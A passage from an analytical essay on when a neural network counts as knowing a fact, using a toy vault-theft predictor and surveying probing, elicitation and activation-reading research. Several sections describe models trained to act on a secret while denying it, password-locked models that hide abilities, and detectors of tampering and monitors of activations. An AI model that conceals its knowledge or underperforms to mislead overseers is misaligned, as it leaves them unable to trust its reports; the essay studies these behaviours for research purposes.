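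Whether a state is usable also depends on what is reading it, so it makes little sense to call a state usable without saying what can use it. Baker and colleagues compare the signals leaving the eye to an encrypted file. The signals contain enough information to identify an object, but extracting that information takes something like the rest of the person's visual system, just as reading the file takes a key.

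If the reader can be a component that somebody adds, such as an honest reporter, the theft unit is clearly usable. But people can also add a reader to snow, such as a tracker who knows what the prints mean, without giving the snow any knowledge. Anyone who counts the theft unit as knowledge therefore has to explain why adding a reporter reveals what the *predictor* knows. One possible answer is that the predictor has already done the difficult part by working out from the robber's movements that a theft is taking place.

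Further training is another way to make the unit usable, and it might take very little. Suppose we want the predictor to forecast whether the scale will register a disturbance, which happens in every theft and at no other time. We add an output r = v × h₂, with v starting at 0, and train it on the squared error. In the first theft scene h₂ is 1, the forecast is 0 and the right answer is 1. The slope of the loss with respect to v is

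2 × (0 − 1) × 1 = −2.

With a step size of 0.5, one training step changes a single weight, v, from 0 to 1. The forecast is then right in every scene.

Because the change is so small, almost all of the ability to forecast the disturbance must have come from the predictor. This could mean that the predictor already knew about the theft and lacked only a way to apply its knowledge. But one of Stich's other examples suggests that the training step might instead turn an existing record into new knowledge. In an experiment, men found a woman more attractive in a photograph retouched to enlarge her pupils, although they generally couldn't say what was different about it. If asked about the pupils, some of the men might notice that they were larger. Stich thinks it more natural to say that the question would lead them to form a new belief than that it would bring out one they already had.

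We cannot tell which of these descriptions is right from the size of the change. It is also unclear how large a change to allow. Baker and colleagues note that adapting a trained network to a new task requires only that it contain the right information in a usable format, regardless of how it used that information before. With enough further training, a network could come to use almost anything that its activations determine. Yetman does not set a limit either, and leaves readers to interpret "can exploit" according to their preferred theory of ability.

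The clearest standard is that a model knows a fact only if it can use it without a change to its weights. The predictor with the extra input q can answer a question about the scale without such a change, but the original predictor cannot, so by this standard the original does not know about the theft.

But if the weights have to stay fixed, the predictor can use its theft unit only if the unit would make an appropriate difference to the output on some input. "Usable" then means that the predictor would use the unit in some situation, even one that never arises. The middle position is therefore also a use requirement, applied to a wider range of behavior than the predictor has shown so far.

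## Does explaining more of the model's behavior count the note as knowledge?

If knowing a fact means being ready to use it in some situation, the explained behaviors B should include the model's behavior in that situation. The definition allows this because it leaves the choice of B to the researcher. A researcher who thinks a narrow B unfairly excludes the theft unit can choose a broader one.

There are six natural ways to enlarge B, and each gives credit to a different kind of idle fact.

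| Behaviors added to B | The theft unit now counts if |
|---|---|
| 1. The same output on more inputs | it changes the image in some of the added scenes |
| 2. Other outputs | it affects a forecast of something besides the image |
| 3. Later outputs | it affects a later frame |
| 4. Answers to direct questions | it affects the answer when someone asks about the diamond |
| 5. Behavior under new prompts | some other wording or context makes it affect an answer |
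| 6. Behavior after further training | training connects it to an output |

### The same image in more scenes

Suppose that robbers leave nothing on the pedestal and that the predictor computes

ŷ = h₁ × (1 − h₂).

With the lamp off, h₁ is 0 and the image is dark whatever the theft unit's value. If B contains only scenes with the lamp off, the best explanation of the images is that the lamp is off, and the theft unit is idle. If B also includes scenes with the lamp on, replacing h₂ with its average raises the loss from 0 to 0.045, and explaining why some of the images are dark requires mentioning the theft.

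The predictor then counts as knowing about thefts in the dark too, although those thefts still don't affect its images. That seems reasonable here, because the same unit and weights operate in every scene.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a similar pattern in a transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. In any position, some squares have no effect on which moves are legal next. Probes could still read the contents of those squares better than chance, though less reliably than the contents of squares that mattered.

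To find out why, Rofin and colleagues divided the training signal into parts. The part from predicting the very next move helped the network represent the relevant squares but had no detectable effect on the irrelevant ones. Two other parts led the network to represent the irrelevant squares. One came from predicting later moves, for which those squares might matter. The other arose because a transformer applies the same weights at every position in a sequence, so weights trained to track a square where it matters also track it where it doesn't.

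A square that is irrelevant to the model's next move in one position isn't needed to explain that move, but an explanation of the model's moves across many positions has to include the mechanism that tracks the square.

### Insurance claims and other outputs

More scenes do not help the theft unit in the original predictor, where the robber's copy is perfect and the image never depends on the theft. Suppose, though, that the predictor has a second output that the researcher had ignored. It also forecasts whether the vault's owner will file an insurance claim. A claim follows a theft with probability 0.9 and never occurs otherwise. The predictor outputs "claim" with probability

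p = 0.9 × h₂,

and "no claim" the rest of the time.

The uncertainty about an event with probability p, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Thefts happen in a tenth of the scenes, and the predictor outputs "claim" in 9% of all scenes. An explanation without the theft unit gives only this overall rate, which leaves an uncertainty of H(0.09), or about 0.44 bits per prediction. An explanation with the unit leaves no uncertainty in scenes without a theft and H(0.9), or about 0.47 bits, in scenes with one, which averages to 0.1 × 0.47, or about 0.05 bits per prediction. The theft unit therefore explains about 0.39 bits per prediction.

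When the images were the only behavior to explain, mentioning the theft unit added perhaps 5 bits to the explanation and saved none. With the claims included, the savings make up for those 5 bits after 13 predictions, so the best explanation includes the theft. The predictor therefore knows of the theft relative to the images and claims together, even though the weight from the theft unit to the image is still 0.

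Ablation leads to the same conclusion. Replacing h₂ with its average of 0.1 makes the predictor predict a 9% chance of a claim for every scene, which raises its loss on the claims from 0.05 to 0.44 bits. The theft unit also meets Christiano's use condition, because the predictor's behavior depends on the theft and this improves its performance.

The second output also partly answers the objection that nothing in the predictor makes the unit a record of *theft*, because reversing the unit would now make the predictor predict claims on ordinary days and none after thefts. The claims alone do not fix the meaning completely, since the unit could equally stand for "something the insurance covers". Predicting the reading on the scale under the pedestal, or a police report, would narrow it down further.

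The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has suggested something similar for its own experiments. In one proposed test, a robot and a robber push rocks and a diamond around a grid, while a model predicts what two cameras and a pressure plate will register. ARC expects the model would probably need extra prediction targets, such as the actual state of the grid, to learn how this world works. The model would then have a use for the diamond's position even when the camera and plate readings did not depend on it.

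Language models produce many kinds of output, so they offer a more realistic test. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to act on a fact while denying that they knew it. For one model, they wrote first-person questions about subjects such as health and lifestyle, where a good answer depends on the user's gender. They trained one version on answers that always suited a woman and another on answers that always suited a man, and trained both to deny knowing the user's gender. No prompt or training example stated the gender, so each version had to infer it from the answers it was trained on.

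The researchers then tested each model on new two-choice questions that only someone who knew the gender could reliably answer. The original model scored close to chance. The trained models did about as well as the original model did when the prompt stated the gender.

If B contains only the model's replies to "What's my gender?", the gender seems to explain very little, since the model replies with a denial either way. If B also contains the advice, nobody can explain the advice without the gender. Cywiński and colleagues built two other kinds of model on the same pattern. One hints at a secret word that it never states, and the other follows an encoded instruction that it refuses to reveal.

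### Outputs that come later

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a fact that the model doesn't use for the next token may affect a much later one.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguished two reasons why a model computes features at one position that are useful at later ones. In pre-caching, the model computes something it doesn't need for the next token because it may be useful later. In breadcrumbs, the features most useful for the next token also happen to be useful later. Only pre-caching produces facts that the model doesn't use for the next token. To measure it, they trained "myopic" models, whose training never adjusts the computation at one position to benefit a later one. The amount by which an ordinarily trained model outperforms a myopic one indicates how much pre-caching helps.

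Their clearest result comes from an artificial task. At each position n, a small transformer receives a random number xₙ and a switch zₙ, which is on with probability p. It has to output

- xₙ, if the switch is off
- sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀), if the switch is on.

The value sin(10xₙ) is useless at position n and becomes useful only if the switch is on at one of the next ten positions. The probability that the switch is off at all ten is (1 − p)¹⁰, which is about 90% when p is 0.01.

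The transformers learned to compute the value anyway. With p at 0.01, the ordinary transformer had a loss of 0.096 and the myopic one had a loss of 1.10, on a scale where always answering 0 scores 1.26. Computing the value at every position therefore gave a far lower loss than leaving the computation until an output needed it, even though about nine times out of ten no later output used the value.

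If B is the output at position n, the value is idle. If B includes all the outputs in that sequence, the value is still idle about 90% of the time. It reliably counts as knowledge only when B includes other sequences in which the switch came on. The same could be true of a theft unit if the robber's copies almost always lasted but occasionally clouded over in a later frame.

Ordinary text seems to involve less pre-caching, at least in small models. When Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on text, the loss was 3.28 with ordinary training, 3.40 with myopic training, and 5.33 for a version that could not use anything from earlier positions. Most of what the model carried forward was therefore also useful when it was computed. Pre-caching became more important as models grew, but the largest model they tested had only 2.8 billion parameters.

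Rofin and colleagues found a larger difference in tiny models trained on children's stories, with a loss of 2.53 for ordinary training and 3.29 for myopic training, although the myopic models learned simple grammar equally well. In Gemma 2, a language model from Google, they also removed individual features at a token and computed

Q = total change in the predictions after the next token ÷ change in the prediction of the next token.

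A feature with a very high Q has little effect on the next token but matters for later ones. Features with very high or very low Q were more likely than others to concern code and similar formal text.

How far ahead a researcher needs to look depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that on tasks governed by a grammar, what a model computes before its output relates mainly to the next few tokens. On path-finding tasks, it carries comparatively more information about later tokens. A researcher who looks only ten tokens ahead might therefore include nearly all the relevant facts on a grammar task but miss many on a path-finding task.

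### Answers to direct questions

Asking a model about a fact gives it a chance to use that fact. If the vault's predictor has an input for questions and a connection from the theft unit to its answers, the theft unit counts as knowledge once B includes those answers.

A wrong answer or a denial is harder to interpret. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that their models can refuse a direct question without using the secret, and they found the secret present internally during only some of the refusals. So a direct question may be a poor way to detect whether a model uses a fact. But a denial does not remove the credit for knowledge based on the model's advice, because an explanation of the larger set of behavior still has to cover that advice.

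A model may also fail to produce an answer that some reader could recover from its activations. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inside-Out* with about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, products' makers, musicians' record labels and books' authors. These facts are stored in the model's weights, whereas a model works out the theft from a scene, but an explanation of the model's behavior can include either kind of fact.

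They put each question to three language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and sampled 1,000 answers from each model. Another language model marked the answers as correct or incorrect. The researchers then compared several ways of scoring the answers, using the measure

K = share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct one scores higher.

They called a score external if it used only the model's output probabilities. The external scores were the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of replying "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. The internal score came from a linear probe they had trained on the model's activations for other questions. On average, K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best external score. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

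For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 of the model's answers were wrong. When the researchers added the right answer by hand, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer in 9% of questions, although the model had never produced it. The share fell to 7.2% when they counted only questions where the model also gave the right answer a probability below 1%.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same code. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and never generated the right answer, "Volvo Buses". When asked to check candidate answers, it gave both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" a 0.98 probability of being true. Only the probe ranked both correct answers above all four incorrect ones.

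The fact about the bus explains at most a little of the answers Gemma generated. It helps explain how Gemma judged proposed answers, since "Volvo Buses" scored far above several wrong ones. How much the model knows therefore depends on whether B contains open questions or requests to check an answer. The probe did better still, but that is evidence only that the information can be decoded.

B might also contain only the words a model produces, or the probabilities behind them as well. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) argues that most of what earlier work called hidden knowledge is already in those probabilities. It used tasks in which a model judges whether something is valid, and ranked the cases by how strongly the model favored "yes" over "no". Without a probe, this ranking scored between 0.887 and 0.980, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking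 scores 1. A probe added 0.076 for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but only 0.008 for one with 8 billion.

The models still often gave the wrong answer because their threshold for saying "yes" was in the wrong place, and correcting the threshold closed the gap. Such a model might say "yes" to nearly everything, so the fact would seem idle if B recorded only "yes" and "no", but plainly active if B recorded how confident each "yes" was. The same study also found that, for generated answers, ten simple surface features matched or beat probes on new material. So some of what probes detect in work of this kind may not be knowledge of the fact.

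### New prompts

A model that fails one question about a fact may answer another correctly. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. By their definition, a model *encodes* a fact if it can usually reproduce it when given the text that originally preceded it. To *know* the fact, the model must usually answer all four questions about it correctly. Two of these ask for the item that came second in the passage, and two ask for the item that came first. For example, a model might say where Oasis played its first gig but not which famous band first played at the Boardwalk club.

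The strongest models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26% to 34% without written reasoning. Rare facts were the main difficulty. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from little-read pages and 99.5% of those from popular ones. Among the facts it encoded, it could directly recall only 63.3% of the rare ones, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. Most models also did worse on reversed questions than on ordinary ones, but when they could choose the answer from a list, they did about as well on reversed questions, or better.

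Testing more prompts can only add to the facts a model encodes, because one successful prompt is enough for encoding, while testing more questions can only reduce the facts it knows, because knowing requires success on every question. The explanation-based definition works like encoding, since one prompt on which the fact makes a difference can be enough to bring it into the explanation, no matter how many others the model fails. People who think knowledge must be reliable will find this too generous. Calderon and colleagues required success on every question because they thought factual knowledge should survive changes in a question's wording and direction.

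Another way to change the conditions is to let a model reason in writing before it answers. In the models designed for such reasoning, this recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they encoded but could not recall directly, but only 5% to 20% of the facts they did not encode. We would expect a smaller difference if the reasoning only produced good guesses.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested whether the content of the reasoning supplies the answer. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Compared with no reasoning, this filler raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Using the sentence only once helped less, so the extra computation seems to matter, not just the switch to reasoning mode.

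The filler contains no facts, so the additional correct answers must have come from information the model already had. Real reasoning helped more than filler, and Gekhman and colleagues found that it did so mainly by recalling related facts, which made the answer easier to find. When they gave the model a short list of those facts with its reasoning switched off, it recovered most of the gain. It is less clear that recalling related facts only reveals stored answers, because those facts may also let the model work out an answer it had not stored.

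*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compared four reasoning models with and without an instruction to think step by step, and concluded that by default they do not reason in the way that best recalls facts. Further training can improve their reasoning for recall. A researcher who tested only the default prompt would therefore count some facts as unused even though the model can access them.

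### Further training

None of these additions makes the original theft unit count as knowledge, because it isn't connected to any output. Training could connect it, and for the scale forecast a single training step was enough. But with enough labeled scenes, training could also teach a predictor without a theft unit to recognize thefts, so success after training would not show that a predictor had known about the thefts before.

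Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, try to separate bringing out an existing ability, which they call elicitation, from teaching a new one. The two can look identical before training, since both models fail the task. Their proposal is to measure how much usable information the training had to put in:

EDL = sum over n examples of (loss just before training on that example) − n × (the final model's loss on new examples).

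Excess description length (EDL) is measured in bits. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and starts by guessing, which adds 1 bit per answer. The EDL is 1 bit if the model answers every question correctly after one example, and 100 bits if it guesses through 100 examples first.

One of their simplified models suggests why elicitation needs so few examples. In it, a learner chooses among a set of possible rules, and the examples rule out the wrong ones. In the vault case, a predictor with a theft unit might have to choose among only four simple rules for the scale, which takes 2 bits: the scale follows the brightness, the theft unit, or the opposite of either. A predictor with no such unit might have to choose among a million ways of combining the robber's movements, which takes about 20 bits. A yes-or-no label provides at most 1 bit on average, so the second predictor would typically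 need at least 20 examples, even if every example were ideal.

Experiments are consistent with this. *Bits That Count* reports that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to perform equally well, and that a single example is sometimes enough to elicit a large part of a model's best performance. The result held for several model families and for tasks from arithmetic to reading comprehension. Controlled experiments linked the difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and that training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it.

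These studies mostly concern abilities, but individual facts seem to behave similarly. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) trained a model to match medical terms to their identification codes. The model learned a pair sooner when it already showed stronger signs of the association before this training.

Researchers can misread fast learning in two ways. First, the model may be learning only the output format, whether or not it already had the right answer. Donoway and colleagues point out that a model picks up a required format quickly, so its loss can fall early in training even if it has not become any better at the task. They recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer. Second, a training example about the Volvo B58 can state who makes it, which teaches the model the fact being tested. To show that a model already had a fact, researchers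 have to train it on other facts and then test it on one whose answer was not in that training data.

With these precautions, the original theft unit would pass. But this does not quite make the theft part of the explanation of the original predictor's behavior. The successful forecasts come from a second predictor with different weights, and B now contains outputs that the original predictor would never produce. To count the original predictor as knowing about the theft, the definition needs an extra rule that a model also knows whatever a slightly altered version of it would use, and a limit on how much the model can be altered.

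### Records that remain outside

Without retraining the model, enlarging B lets a fact count as knowledge if the model uses it in some places but not others. The Othello squares, the user's gender and the theft behind an insurance claim all count once the researcher includes outputs where the model uses them. The researcher can include all the frames, which removes much of the arbitrariness in saying that a model knows of a theft relative to ten frames but not nine.

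Explaining more of the model's behavior cannot make the note count as knowledge if no output depends on it. Deleting the theft unit from the original predictor would leave its output unchanged on every possible input. So however many outputs B contains, an explanation of the smaller predictor's outputs also covers the original's, once we add that the extra unit has no effect.

The best explanation of B can also miss a record that the model reads only in a situation nobody thought to include. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) built language models with abilities that appear only when the prompt contains a password. If B contains thousands of prompts but not the password, the best explanation of the model's answers may simply be that it lacks the ability. According to a summary of the paper, fine-tuning was the best way to reveal the abilities without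 the password, while giving the model a few worked examples in the prompt was moderately successful. So retraining can catch some of what a list of prompts misses, but it involves examining an altered model.

Choosing the prompts at random would not help much. If a situation comes up once in a million inputs, a random sample of 10,000 has a 99% chance of missing it. Even when B includes the situation, the situation may carry too little weight to affect the explanation. Suppose the vault's predictor forecasts insurance claims in only one scene in a thousand. The theft unit then saves an average of 0.00039 bits per scene, so B needs almost 13,000 scenes before the savings cover the 5 bits needed to mention the unit.

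A researcher could instead define B as everything the model would output on any possible input. That set contains the password by definition. But nobody could run the model on every possible input, so the researcher would have to find the dormant connection in the weights.

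## When does a wider definition count too much as knowledge?

Even if B contains the predictor's outputs on every possible input, the original theft unit is not part of the explanation, because no output depends on it. Someone who is sure that the predictor knows of the theft could also count the predictor's activations as behavior, or the answers that another system would give after reading those activations. Either change would add the theft unit to the explanation, along with almost everything else.

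### Everything the input determines

Suppose B includes the value of every unit. An explanation of B then has to account for why h₂ is 1 in some scenes and 0 in others, and the reason is the theft. But any fact that a unit represents likewise helps to explain at least that unit's value, so no fact that the network represents can be idle.

Counting the answers of any possible reader widens the definition further, because a reader can do calculations that the network never did. Suppose a network's state contains the number 3,127. A reader that divides it by each prime in turn will find on the sixteenth division that 3,127 = 53 × 59. If that reader's answers belong to B, the network knows the factors, even if it cannot divide. By the same reasoning, a network that stored a 600-digit number would know the number's factors even if nobody had ever found them.

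Information theory gives the same result. The mutual information between a property T and a representation R is

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about T in bits and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal reader of R. The number 3,127 leaves no uncertainty about its factors, so by this measure it contains all the information about them.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, used this measure to question what probes can show. Suppose a language model turns a sentence S into representations R(S). For any property T of the sentence, such as the part of speech of one of its words,

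I(T; R(S)) ≤ I(T; S),

because processing a sentence can lose information about it but cannot add any. If no two sentences produce the same representations, which Pimentel and colleagues considered a mild assumption, an ideal reader could work back from R(S) to S. The representations have then lost nothing, and the two sides are equal. We know before running any experiment that they contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does.

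In the vault example too, if different footage and actions always lead to different activations, the activations contain everything that the footage and actions reveal about a theft. This can be true of a predictor with a theft unit, one without, and even one with random weights. But the reason for crediting the original predictor with knowledge was that it had already worked out from the robber's movements that a theft was taking place. A definition that gives the same credit to a network that has worked out nothing does not capture that reason.

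Flint met a similar problem when considering mutual information as a physical definition of knowledge. In Flint's example, a computer uses a camera to find an object in a shipping container and stores its location. The mutual information between the computer and the location rises, as it should. But light from the object also makes tiny changes to the computer's case, so the case gains information about the location. Flint concluded that information seems necessary for knowledge but not sufficient, since mutual information doesn't capture whether the information is useful and accessible. Light from other things might blur the traces on the case, but a neural network's activations normally follow exactly from its input and weights, so similar noise wouldn't remove the problem there.

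Real probes can extract much less information than ideal ones. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT's representations with simpler word vectors that ignore context. In theory, BERT's representations contain at least as much information about a word's part of speech, since an ideal probe could recover the word from them. But in six of 11 languages, the probes did no better with BERT. In Finnish, they left 0.25 bits of uncertainty with BERT and 0.19 with the simpler vectors. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should study how *easily* a probe can extract information, though ease of extraction still needed a rigorous definition.

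### Readers that supply the answer

When a reader reports a theft, it may have found the theft in the activations or worked it out for itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check. Suppose a probe has learned to label words by part of speech. In the control task, the researcher gives each word a random label, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb. Since the labels follow no rule of language, Hewitt and Liang reasoned that only the probe itself could learn them. They measured

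selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

At similar accuracy on parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than probes that were themselves small neural networks.

Comparing accuracy on real and random labels works less well when the reader is powerful. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used a pretrained language model as the reader, which scored about 94% on real parts of speech and 74% on random ones. Its selectivity, the gap between these scores, was low, although other tests suggested that it learned little of the task by itself. The random labels depend on which word is present, and the representations encode that, so success on the control task need not come from the reader alone. Pimentel and colleagues also objected that selectivity rewards probes for being bad at memorizing, and they recommended using the most accurate probe available. That is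 good advice for estimating mutual information, but it doesn't separate what the reader contributes from what the network contributes.

How a probe was trained also matters. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) found that a probe on the language model GPT-J judged one set of factual claims correctly 71.0% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 50.4% of the time. This gap may overstate how much the model knew but didn't report, because the probe had learned from many labeled examples and the model had seen none. When the researchers trained another model, GPT2-XL, on labeled examples, its own answers beat a probe on the original version by 4 percentage points on these claims, though the probe stayed slightly ahead on a different set.

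Some recent readers are whole language models. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trains models to take another model's activations as part of a prompt and answer questions about them in ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method in which one model describes an activation in words and another tries to rebuild it from the description. These readers have learned so much in their own training that it can be hard to tell whether a fact in their output came from the model being studied or from the reader itself.

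Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether such readers add anything to the input text. On questions about simple facts, such as a country's currency, a reader with access to Llama 3.1's activations averaged 64% correct, the same as Llama 3.1 given only the text. They also reconstructed the text from the activations and answered from the reconstruction, which worked about as well on most kinds of question. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* calls this shortcut text inversion and attributes many of the oracles' apparent successes to it.

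Li and colleagues also taught a model facts about invented people, with invented countries and foods. Readers that had not learned these facts never recovered them from the model's activations. The researchers then taught the facts to the readers but not to the model. The readers gave the answers they had been taught 12% to 50% of the time, depending on the question and the method, whereas a faithful reader would have scored zero. In the vault, a reader that had learned about robberies could similarly report a theft even if the predictor had no record of one.

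Other experiments rule out the input text as the source. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on more varied tasks and gave them activations from prompts that contained only an invented person's name. The oracles recovered facts about that person roughly 14% of the time for open-weight models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5, although they often guessed wrong and did not express uncertainty. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gave the same text to models fine-tuned to conceal the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The secret word appeared in descriptions of their activations at 14% to 27% of positions. Because the text was identical, it cannot explain why the answers differed. This result is consistent with Pimentel and colleagues' inequality because the inequality concerns properties of the input, and the secret word was in the weights.

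Whether a description adds anything can also depend on which model reads the text. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model, to identify a writer's age group, historical period or native language. Under almost every wording, it was more accurate with descriptions of its own activations than with the text. But the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, which left less for the descriptions to add. So the clues were in the text, and Qwen's activations had made some of them easier to use.

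Attempts to make the readers more reliable have had mixed results. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) discouraged text inversion by giving an oracle activations from the first part of a model's written reasoning and asking about the second part. Together with other changes, this raised the score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance, but the oracles still often invented details. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) found that an autoencoder's descriptions matched the right activation in all 320 comparisons. But the same scoring method scored a true description higher than one with a single false claim only 60.2% of the time, which could be chance given that there were just 35 cases and guessing would give 50%. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an autoencoder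 that rebuilt activations almost as well as others even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

A failure to mention the theft would prove little either. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether a concept is present in an activation from whether an oracle can put it into words.

In the small predictor, a researcher could test the reader by setting h₂ to 0 during a theft and changing nothing else. If the reader stops reporting the theft, it was relying on the theft unit; otherwise, it got the answer elsewhere. But even if the reader relies on the unit, this shows only that the reader can use the record, not that the predictor does, since the predicted image stays the same throughout. This distinction matters in practice. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that tools for reading activations gave no advantage over reading the transcript alone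 in predicting how changes to a prompt would alter a model's behavior. The tools often described both the relevant concept and the behavior, but rarely whether one caused the other.

### Choosing the questions to get the answer

Counting only the predictor's own outputs avoids these problems, but someone still has to choose which outputs to include. For the predictor that forecasts insurance claims, the best explanation included the theft unit only once B contained 13 forecasts. A researcher who thinks the predictor knows of the theft can therefore get that verdict by including the thirteenth forecast, while one who disagrees can get the opposite verdict about the same predictor by stopping at 12.

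A researcher can reasonably choose outputs because they could reveal a theft, just as a doctor who suspects a disease orders the test that detects it. The test can still come back negative, and the original theft unit would fail every such test. The choice becomes circular when the researcher keeps adding outputs until the theft counts as known, or rejects any set that gives an unwelcome answer. To prevent this, the researcher could choose B before examining the model or use a rule that applies to every fact, such as including all the forecasts that the vault's owner will rely on.

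Adjusting B to fit our intuitions would also weaken Christiano's answer to Kumar's charge that the approach is unfalsifiable. If we enlarge B whenever a model seems to us to know something that no explanation reflects, we make every such counterexample fit the definition.

### A rare fact in a large total

Enlarging B can also make a known fact stop counting as knowledge if explanations may leave out a small fraction of what they are supposed to explain. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) allows this in its plan for detecting anomalies. Even a carefully prepared training set might contain a little tampering, so ARC picks a small number ε larger than the probability of tampering and accepts explanations that account for at least 1 − ε of the behavior.

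An anomaly detector benefits from explanations that can leave out rare mechanisms, because tampering should be one of them. ARC does not propose the same allowance as a test of knowledge. If a fact explained too little, a definition of knowledge with this allowance would imply that the model did not know it.

Suppose the predictions for all the vault's cameras account for 10,000 bits in each scene, and the theft unit accounts for 0.39 bits through the insurance claim. The unit's share of the total is

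0.39 ÷ 10,000.39 ≈ 0.004%.

If an explanation may omit 0.1% of the total, it can leave out about 10 bits, which is enough to drop the theft unit. If there were only one camera, accounting for 100 bits, the theft unit's share would be about 0.39%, and the explanation would have to include it. Adding cameras unrelated to the theft changes the verdict from "known" to "not known".

The unit's share stays at 0.004% however many scenes are added, because the bits for the cameras add up just as fast. Adding scenes did help when the unit only had to save more bits than it took to mention it.

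A smaller ε would keep the theft in the explanation, but at ε = 0 the explanation would also have to cover every minor quirk of the predictor. It isn't obvious how small ε should be, and ARC's detector has a similar problem. In one of ARC's examples, a billion equally important mechanisms make the diamond look stable, and ε is one in a billion. The detector could then wrongly flag any one of these harmless mechanisms as tampering.

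Something similar may happen when researchers train natural language autoencoders. Bazzani and Mossing found that with longer training, the autoencoders' descriptions of activations became more useful for reconstructing those activations but less informative about a text's historical period and the techniques behind a model's mathematical answers. They suggest that training may replace facts that contribute little to reconstruction with facts that contribute more.

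### Five ways to limit the definition

A limit on the definition should exclude the factors of 3,127, at least when the network has done nothing to find them, without excluding too much else. The table applies five possible limits to those factors, the original theft unit, and a theft unit that the predictor uses only to forecast insurance claims.

| Limit | Original theft unit | Theft unit used only for claims | Factors of 3,127 | Main cost |
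|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound the reader's computation | Known | Known | Known only to a reader that can do enough divisions | The choice of reader decides |
| Count only behaviors that training selected for | Not known | Known if training scored the claims | Not known | The verdict depends on the model's history |
| Require several unrelated outputs | Not known | Not known | Not known | Excludes narrow but clear knowledge |
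| Judge each behavior separately | Not known | Known | Not known | Someone must divide up the behaviors |
| Say only "knows relative to B" | Not known relative to any of the predictor's outputs | Known relative to the claims, but not the images | Known only if B includes the answers of a reader that factors | Gives no overall verdict |

Bounding the reader's computation is the most developed of these ideas. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure of information that depends on what the observer can compute. For a family V of permitted readers, the usable information that X provides about Y is

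I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X),

where H_V is the uncertainty that remains for the best reader in V, first without X and then with it. As *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) explains, decrypting a text increases its usable information, and the measure turns into ordinary mutual information when V contains every possible function. The collapse into information is therefore what happens when nobody limits the reader.

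Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through computation. Suppose two units are each on half the time, independently, and a theft happens whenever exactly one of them is on. An ideal reader gets 1 bit from the pair, but a linear probe that outputs a probability can do no better than always answering 50%, so it gets 0 bits. If the next layer computes whether exactly one unit is on, a linear probe on that layer can get the full bit.

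This limit fits the intuition that the original theft unit is knowledge, since a linear probe can decode all 0.47 bits about the theft from it. But the verdict depends on the reader. For example, ten divisions are too few to factor 3,127 by trying the primes in order, but 20 are enough. A researcher can also subtract what the reader could have learned from the footage. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines such a measure, the information usable beyond a given variable. The answer would still differ between a weak reader and a strong one, as it did for Qwen and Claude. The limit also counts as knowledge any leftover information that a simple probe can decode, such as the verb tense in Ravichander and colleagues' networks, whether or not the model uses it.

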